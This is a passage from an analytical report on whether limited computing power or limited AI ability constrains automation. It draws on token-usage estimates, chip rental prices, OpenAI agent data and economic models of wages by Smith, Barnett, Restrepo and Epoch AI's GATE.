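The demand range comes from the habits of a few heavy users. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 and the input that goes with them. About 47% of developers use AI daily, which is 14 million of the world's 30 million or so software engineers. If they all used as much as Apple allows, they would need

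14 million × 25 million ÷ 86,400 seconds = 4 billion tokens per second.

The lower end of the range is based on usage at Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. That is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, if agents read 25 tokens for every one they write. Both ends of the range estimate how many tokens software engineers would use if they all behaved like those at one rich company. They leave out everyone else and don't measure what anyone bought.

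The newsletter Exponential View estimates actual use worldwide at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. That total includes input, so the number of output tokens depends on the ratio of input to output. The table splits the 5 billion into input and output using the same input lengths as Epoch AI's capacity figures.

| Input for every 1,000 output tokens | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Actual use (output tokens per second) | Capacity ÷ use |
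|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

On these figures the world had plenty of capacity to spare in early 2026, even for long texts. But the calculation assumes that every GB200 and GB300 runs one model for customers around the clock. OpenAI used only about 44% of its chips that way in 2025. The most popular models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6. If each token took ten times as much hardware, the middle row's margin would shrink to

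31 × 0.44 ÷ 10 = 1.4.

The industry's other AI chips, which supply about 60% of its computing power, would add to that margin, though many of them do other work. An average margin of 1.4 would not be enough for the busiest hours of the working day. Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at peak times and encouraged them to work at other hours, which suggests it has too few chips for the peaks and some to spare at night.

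Epoch AI acknowledges most of these problems. It does not know how large the models behind the token counts are, or whether small ones account for most of the growth. Prices have also changed a lot, which affects usage. Efficiency gains can raise demand for large models by making them more useful, or lower it by letting small models replace them.

Because demand grows about three times as fast as capacity, the date of a shortage depends heavily on the starting level of demand. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake capacity in less than five months if it started at 4 billion tokens per second, but would take more than three years if it started at 200 million. The token counts therefore support Epoch AI's view that demand is catching up with supply, but they can't show whether it has already caught up.

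### The jump in agent use

Much of the recent growth comes from agents. Quilici and colleagues date the surge to November 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, quickly became popular, and report that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial systems. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's median researcher generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

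Use outside OpenAI has grown less evenly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using OpenAI's agent, Codex, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

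New chips cannot explain a 56-fold increase, because at 4.6-fold a year the world's capacity to run agents would have grown only about 2.4-fold in those seven months. OpenAI could give its staff more computing power by taking it from other uses, but it could have done that earlier too. The increase probably came mainly from agents becoming good enough for people to trust them with longer tasks. Until late 2025, the agents' ability had limited their use for those tasks. People also needed time to learn the new tools, and OpenAI's staff have stronger reasons than most to use them.

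Once AI agents were good enough, demand from paying customers grew faster than the supply of computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing power reportedly doubled in the next quarter.

### Rental prices

Companies that need AI chips can rent them by the hour, and rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Most later figures also show increases. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). According to DoNews, Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing long contracts for chips of the H100's generation were paying twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. Nvidia benefits when people think its chips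 are scarce, but computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as newer models replace it, so rising rents for the H100, a chip from 2022, are strong evidence of a shortage.

Advertised rates can overstate what customers pay. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

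The shortage also showed signs of easing in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" over several weeks. In the last week of November, the B300's rent fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, though the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). One week's change is weak evidence, and unsold servers can pile up during a shortage if buyers have nowhere to plug them in. But if rents kept falling while people still did most of the work, it would be hard to argue that a lack of chips was protecting their jobs.

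### What an agent costs at these rents

A GB200 rack can run about 790 Kimi K2.6 agents on long texts, or 11 per chip. At the B200's rent of $9.52 an hour, the hardware for each agent costs about $0.87 an hour if the operator keeps the chip fully loaded.

The typical full-time employee in the United States earns about $30 an hour. An agent may need between 48 minutes and nearly eight hours to do an hour of human work, judging by the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks. The hardware for that work would cost between about $0.70 and $7. Even at shortage prices, Kimi K2.6 would be much cheaper than an employee for any job it could do reliably. Where people still do the work, the model's limited ability, the cost of checking its output or the time companies take to reorganise is a more likely reason than the price of chips.

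Li and Bye's agent counts imply that an agent using one of the most capable models needs 6 to 33 times as much hardware as one using Kimi K2.6. That hardware costs about $5 to $29 an hour, before the developer's profit. If such an agent works at about the speed of a person, its cost at the upper end is close to typical pay, and chip prices could easily determine whether an employer uses it.

### The falling price of the same performance

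Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a drop of 92%, or about 47% a quarter. At that rate, a task that costs $29 an hour today would cost a little over $2 an hour after a year.

The largest cloud companies are also increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If spending on running models grows at that rate and each dollar buys 13 times as much as the year before, the amount of work AI could do at a fixed level of ability grows about 22-fold a year. A shortage of computing power for any particular task should then disappear within a year or two. Epoch AI measured the 13-fold gain on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so this depends on whether the gain also holds for paid work.

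Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for the models' quality, the price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, compared with Epoch AI's 92%. Part of the difference is probably that Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a given score, which falls whenever a cheaper model first reaches it, while Zhu's index follows prices across the market. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's result by 0.49 log points a year.

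Zhu also found that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than tokens got cheaper. Buyers who keep using AI for last year's tasks can save a great deal by switching to a small new model, but those who always want the best answer pay about as much as before and use at least as much hardware.

Cheaper tokens can also keep chips in use. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the cost of a token had fallen nearly 60% since May, and that this had increased total use of computing power and left cloud companies with no spare capacity.

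### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents do the company's own research work. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

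These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people presumably keep back many that they expect agents to fail. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that high-level planning was a small part of what agents did. Most of their work was coding, testing and fixing problems.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. That is about ten times what a typical full-time employee in the United States earns, though many OpenAI researchers probably earn a similar amount or more.

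OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges is gross profit, so AI use with a list price of $2,400 would cost OpenAI about $1,200 to provide. During a shortage, however, OpenAI could sell the same computing time to customers, so the list price is a fair measure of the revenue it gives up by using the models itself.

An earlier set of figures gives a rough price for a day of an agent's time. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 a day, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The average must then have been at least

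0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940.

OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of their own work. If an agent-workday means one agent running for eight hours, each cost at least $300 at list prices, more than the roughly $240 a typical employee earns in a day. An employer paying those prices would save nothing by giving an ordinary job to such an agent, unless it worked faster than a person. The price of computing power can therefore be an obstacle to using AI for ordinary jobs that need the best models.

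OpenAI's researchers face little or no such obstacle. The company lets them use as much AI as a large salary would buy, yet it still employs them, and their agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. This is the clearest evidence that AI's ability limits its use in some work even where computing power is plentiful. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support the same conclusion, because all six models failed, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

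OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents can't keep growing this fast for long. Median use quadrupled between mid-August and October, consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that rate, it would exceed $150,000 per researcher per day after six more months. Long before then, OpenAI would have to choose between running its researchers' agents, training models and serving customers.

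### Why a shortage does not settle the question

High rental prices for AI chips show that, with today's models, people want more computing power than they can get at a low price, but they do not show that more chips would replace more workers. Many uses of the chips have little to do with replacing anyone. Developers use them to train new models, Meta uses them to rank posts, and people use them to chat or make pictures.

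Agents also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that better models let a business fix a process that once took too much of its specialists' time. Such demand raises hardware rents without eliminating a job. But AI is clearly replacing some human work. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

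Training makes chip rental prices even harder to interpret. A company that rents 100,000 chips to train a better model raises the price of computing power for everyone, but it rents them because its present model is not capable enough.

Some observations would help to tell the two limits apart.

| Observation | If computing power is the limit | If ability is the limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
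| More chips arrive, but the models stay the same | Employers give AI more of their staff's work | Rents fall and chips stand idle | Rents rose for most of 2026, with reports of unsold servers late in the year |
| A better model arrives, but the number of chips stays the same | Rents rise, and AI does little more work in total | People quickly give AI new kinds of work | Agent use jumped after November 2025, and rents rose afterwards |
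| The price of year-old performance | Stays high | Falls, while people keep doing the harder tasks | Fell quickly on benchmarks |
| An agent gets a larger budget for a task it failed | It usually succeeds | It usually fails again | No clear test on ordinary work |

Each of these can mislead when other things change at the same time. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October while its researchers' spending rose much faster, but OpenAI also introduced better models in those months. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the extra computing power.

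OpenAI could test whether too little computing caused the October failures by repeating the failed tasks with the same model and ten times as many tokens. Any tasks the agents then completed would have been limited by computing, and the number of tokens used would show how many more chips the work needs. If the agents failed most of the tasks again, more chips would not help with those tasks until a better model arrived.

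## Economic models of work when computing power is scarce

Economists have modelled what would happen to jobs and wages if AI could do all human work but there were too few chips to run it everywhere. Whether a person or an AI did a particular job would then depend on what else the chips could be doing. Most of the argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if one producer is better at everything.

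### A small economy with 120 people

In a hypothetical economy, 120 people each work for one hour and can do any of four kinds of job. AI can do all four equally well, but some need more computing time than others.

| Work | Jobs available | Value of each job | Chip-hours AI needs per job | Value per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 100 | $200 | 1 | $200 |
| Accounts | 150 | $100 | 2 | $50 |
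| Tutoring | 200 | $60 | 3 | $20 |
| Filing | 1,000 | $20 | 4 | $5 |

Without AI, 100 people do engineering and 20 do accounts. The wage is $100, because one more worker could only do another set of accounts.

If we add 150 chip-hours, their owners use them where they are worth most, so AI does all the engineering and 25 sets of accounts. All 120 people do accounts, and the wage is still $100, although AI has taken over the most valuable work. The next table shows what happens as the number of chip-hours keeps doubling.

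| Chip-hours | What people do | Price of a chip-hour | Wage | Value of all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineering, accounts | | $100 | $22,000 |
| 150 | Accounts | $50 | $100 | $34,500 |
| 300 | Accounts, tutoring | $30 | $60 | $39,200 |
| 600 | Tutoring | $20 | $60 | $46,200 |
| 1,200 | Filing | $5 | $20 | $50,400 |
| 2,400 | Filing | $5 | $20 | $56,400 |
| 4,800 | Nothing that AI could not also do for free | $0 | $0 | $67,000 |

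Everyone has a job until the last doubling, but the wage falls by four-fifths before then. From 150 to 2,400 chip-hours, the wage equals the price of a chip-hour multiplied by the number of chip-hours AI needs to do a job that both AI and people do. With 600 chip-hours, for example, AI tutoring takes 3 chip-hours at $20 each, so no employer will pay a human tutor more than $60.

The price of a chip-hour falls in this example because the amount of valuable work is fixed. Suppose instead that AI could also do a new kind of research that was worth $50 per chip-hour and could use any number of chips. Nobody would rent out a chip for less than $50 an hour, and the wage would stay at $100 however many chips there were. With 2,400 chip-hours, all the work would be worth $147,000. People would still earn $12,000 between them, but that would be 8% of the total, down from 35% with 150 chip-hours.

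### Smith's case for well-paid human work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than humans at every job. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor instead would give up $1,000 an hour, so the human doctor keeps the job.

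Readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for what AI does best. The value of AI's best uses would rise with the supply of chips, so using AI for less valuable work would stay expensive. He also doubts that supply can grow freely, because the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years.

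Smith republished the essay in 2026 and stressed that it describes a possibility, which depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses lost their jobs to motor vehicles partly because they competed for scarce city land. Smith therefore supports laws to stop datacentres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

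### Why wages could still fall

Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do, but not that it pays well. In Smith's example, a patient gets $1,000 of value from the AI doctor and $200 from the human one. As long as the AI's computing power costs at least $1,000 an hour, the human can charge up to $200. If that price falls to $900, the human can charge no more than $100. At $800, a 60% fall from the original $2,000, the human can charge nothing, because the AI leaves the patient as well off as a free human doctor would.

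The wage falls so fast because of the difference in quality. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, makes the same point about surgeons and delivery drivers, arguing that few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. The reply adds that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, and that the jobs that suit people might change faster than people can retrain. Smith shares the worry about retraining, and imagines medical schools closing during a decade when AI does doctors' work, just before people need the schools again.

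Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall because of a shortage of everything other than AI. AGI here means AI that can replace people in all work. If it can, each new AI worker adds to the supply of labour. Barnett uses a standard formula for the wage:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

L is the amount of labour, including AI, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a tenfold increase in labour lowers the wage by 60% if capital stays the same. A tenfold increase in capital would then return the wage to its original level. But if production also needs land, whose supply is fixed, b might be 0.3, and the wage would end up 21% lower even after both labour and capital had grown tenfold.

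Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. In the long run he expects technology to approach physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. He puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. People could still live well on dividends or government payments.

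Smith's reply about rising demand also has a limit. AI computing power has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. For its price to hold steady, spending on it would have to grow just as fast. The industry's capital spending is now almost 1% of world output, and at that rate it would equal all of today's output in about five years. Unless economic growth speeds up enormously or chip production slows, the price of computing power has to fall before then. Better software lowers wages in the same way as cheaper chips. If AI comes to need half as many chip-hours for tutoring, the most an employer will pay a human tutor also halves.

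### Restrepo's model

Smith and Barnett disagree about how high wages would be, but a more formal model gives a definite answer to what would set them. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic on economics, starts from two assumptions. AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of each kind of work as

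work done = human labour + computing power ÷ α

where α is the computing power needed to do what a person does in the same time. For work that AI cannot do at all, α is infinite.

The model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

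AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, though people may still do some of this work too. If only people did one of these tasks, it would hold back all the others and become so valuable that somebody would use chips for it. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because the chips are worth more elsewhere.

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, wages follow the same rule as in the small economy:

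wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Workers earn the most by specialising in the task, among those they can do, that takes AI the most computing power. The number of units is the amount of computing power AI needs for that task. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, because at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate their work.

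Output then grows as fast as computing power while wages level off, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo's upper limit on that share is

computing power needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + actual computing power)

Total wages would still be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they have no reason to accept less in total. This argument fails if the zone would also need scarce land or energy, and even if it holds, particular groups of workers could still earn less.

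Wages fell in the small economy, but in Restrepo's model total wages rise for as long as a lack of computing power holds AI back. This is because more of one kind of work makes other kinds more valuable in his model. For example, more AI engineering raises the value of the accounts. In the small economy, the value of each job was fixed.

In the model, the path to this end state depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, AI takes over tasks one at a time, starting with those that need the least computing power. Workers move gradually to other tasks, and wages may dip for a while but do not change suddenly. If AI's ability is the limit, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Wages can then drop suddenly, while workers whose tasks AI still cannot do may earn much more for a time.

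### How long computing power would stay scarce

Restrepo gives no dates, but the formula for labour's share allows a rough calculation. Suppose replacing a worker takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Replacing about 3.5 billion workers would then take 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per second, nearly 90 times the capacity of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If that capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach this level in a little under five years, and labour's share could then be no more than half. Three years later the limit would be about 5%. If replacing each worker takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the chips would need about 12 years to match the workforce. Chips can also run at night and at weekends, which would bring these dates forward by a year and a half.

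This calculation assumes that AI can do all work by then and that computing power keeps growing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question both assumptions in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo. They note that the computing power a dollar buys in ordinary processors was growing 48% a year around 2000 but 8% a year by 2013. They think AI chips, which have kept improving for longer, face the same physical limits. If progress slows enough, the economy could settle at a point where more computing power is not worth buying and people keep much of their work.

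Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. How long people stay cheaper depends heavily on how fast costs fall. A task that costs 1,000 times too much to automate would take ten years to become affordable if costs halved each year, but less than three years at the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI measured on benchmarks. Thompson and colleagues expect that computing power will limit automation in some tasks and AI's abilities will limit it in others.

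### GATE

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Epoch AI's GATE, a simulation that anyone can run online, calculates it from investment. *GATE* (2025) describes an economy in which a single planner decides how much to spend on chips, on research into better hardware and software, on other capital and on consumption. The planner also divides computing power between training and inference.

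Training determines which tasks AI can do. Below some amount of training, AI automates nothing new. Above it, each tenfold increase in training automates the same number of additional tasks until AI can do them all. As an illustration, since users choose their own numbers, suppose AI does 10% of tasks at first, further automation starts at 10²⁸ training operations and full automation takes 10³⁴. A model trained with 10³¹ operations is halfway between those two points on a logarithmic scale, so it could do the original 10% of tasks plus half of the other 90%, or 55% in total.

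The computing power available for inference determines how many AI workers can do each task, and GATE calculates that number with the same division as the hardware estimates. Extra inference can also make up for a lack of training, within limits. On one of GATE's settings, using 100 times the inference has the same effect as ten times the training, which would raise the share in the illustration from 55% to 70%. But each digital worker on the hardest of these added tasks then needs 100 times as much computing power as it would with a model given ten times the training. The planner must weigh the cost of a bigger model against the number of workers that the same chips could run.

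In GATE, tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the whole economy's output. Suppose AI can supply unlimited workers for half of all tasks, and tasks are fairly poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of one-half). The economy's total supply of labour, combining human and AI work, then only doubles if people stay in their old jobs, or quadruples if everyone moves to the tasks AI cannot do. More chips would not increase either result until training enabled AI to do more tasks.

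Several assumptions keep computing power scarce in GATE. Doubling the speed at which chips are added more than doubles the cost, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. In the very long run, the heat that computers give off limits total computing power. How long the scarcity lasts depends on the model's settings, above all on how much training full automation takes.

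GATE has no wages or prices, so it cannot show how cheap an agent must be before an employer replaces a person. Epoch AI lists other omissions, including the difference between mental and manual work, new kinds of jobs, limits on training data, competition between companies, and laws that reserve work for people. GATE also leaves out AI research that speeds up technology in the rest of the economy, which could make its growth forecasts too low. Its default setting lets workers change tasks instantly, which could make the forecasts too high.

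### How large a gap in cost would matter

A model of the individual employer can fill in the missing comparison. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) assumes that an employer gives a task to AI when the computing power and the human checking together cost less than the worker:

cost of computing power < wage × (1 − share of an hour spent on checking)

If an employee earns $30 an hour and an AI's work takes ten minutes an hour to check, the employer can spend up to $25 an hour on computing power before the AI costs more than the employee.

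If hardware were the only limit on replacing workers with AI, AI would cost at least $25 an hour in any $30-an-hour job that people still did. If it cost less, employers would rent more chips and bid up the price until the difference disappeared. If AI's cost stayed at a tenth of the wage in such jobs, that would therefore suggest that something other than hardware was limiting its use.

Rents for AI chips are far below the level that a pure hardware shortage would produce. *Compute as People*, a newsletter essay, estimates that an H100 could do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models could already do. If AI could do every $30-an-hour job at that rate, employers would pay up to $50 an hour for an H100. In October 2026 it rented for $2.74 an hour. The gap is much smaller for the most capable models, whose hardware may cost nearly as much per hour as an employee.

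AI can be much cheaper than human labour at current chip rents even when there are too few chips to do everyone's work. *Compute as People* estimates that the computing power for an AI agent to do an hour of a Google engineer's work costs about $6, while the engineer costs about $144, or 24 times as much. Yet the 4 million H100-equivalents installed by the end of 2024 could have run only 8 million such agents, compared with about 1 billion knowledge workers worldwide. Even working around the clock, the agents would have supplied only about 3% of those workers' hours.

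The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cover about a sixth of all knowledge work, assuming they did nothing else. To cover all of it, the hardware needed per hour would have to fall another sixfold. If rents did not change, the engineer's pay would then be about 140 times the agent's cost. If there were more chips, the ratio would not need to be so large.

### Work that more agents cannot speed up

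Some work would go no faster even with unlimited chips, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law gives the most that extra workers can achieve:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and n is the number of workers. If a tenth of a project is sequential, 10 agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents 9.2 times and a million agents 10 times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That would fit if about 90% of scientific work is routine and the rest is a chain of insights, each building on the last.

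Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard growth models overlook a limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double the number of robots it makes, but two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They cannot do it in ten minutes, however many join the project, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

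AI research has the same problem. Training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any single experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records instantly, but Trammell still expects a limit at any given time.

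How much research progress accelerates depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, progress could accelerate as much as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration would be weaker, or research might settle at a faster but steady rate. Nobody has measured which is more likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

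This limit matters less for most ordinary jobs. An employer with enough chips could process a million invoices at once, because each is a separate task. Even in sequential work, a single agent could replace a person if it were cheaper and faster. The limit mainly reduces what companies gain from running huge numbers of agents on one problem.

### Work that needs a body, trust or legal authority

More chips would also do little to automate work that requires something other than thinking. Restrepo assumes that AI can control machines for physical work and that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the assumption about physical work. If AI can do an essential physical task but needs a very large amount of computing power, people keep the task only if computing power stops growing. If no amount of computing power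 is enough, people keep it however many chips there are.

People may want a human to provide some services, however well AI could perform them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They add that this preference would not necessarily stop economic growth, because an economy can grow without more sport.

People could be harder to replace in checking work and taking responsibility for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI does, and that companies running more agents than people can supervise will produce work that only looks useful. It predicts that people will keep the jobs of setting goals, checking results and accepting legal liability. How long they keep them depends partly on whether AI can learn to check other AI reliably and whether the law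 allows it. GATE's developers name lawyers and judges as occupations that regulation might protect.

If AI makes office work plentiful while physical work still needs people, pay should shift towards physical jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario in which AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and grow faster in other occupations. In Restrepo's model, a pay premium for work that still needs people lasts only until machines can do all of a worker's tasks. It then disappears at once if the machines' lack of ability was the only thing preventing automation.
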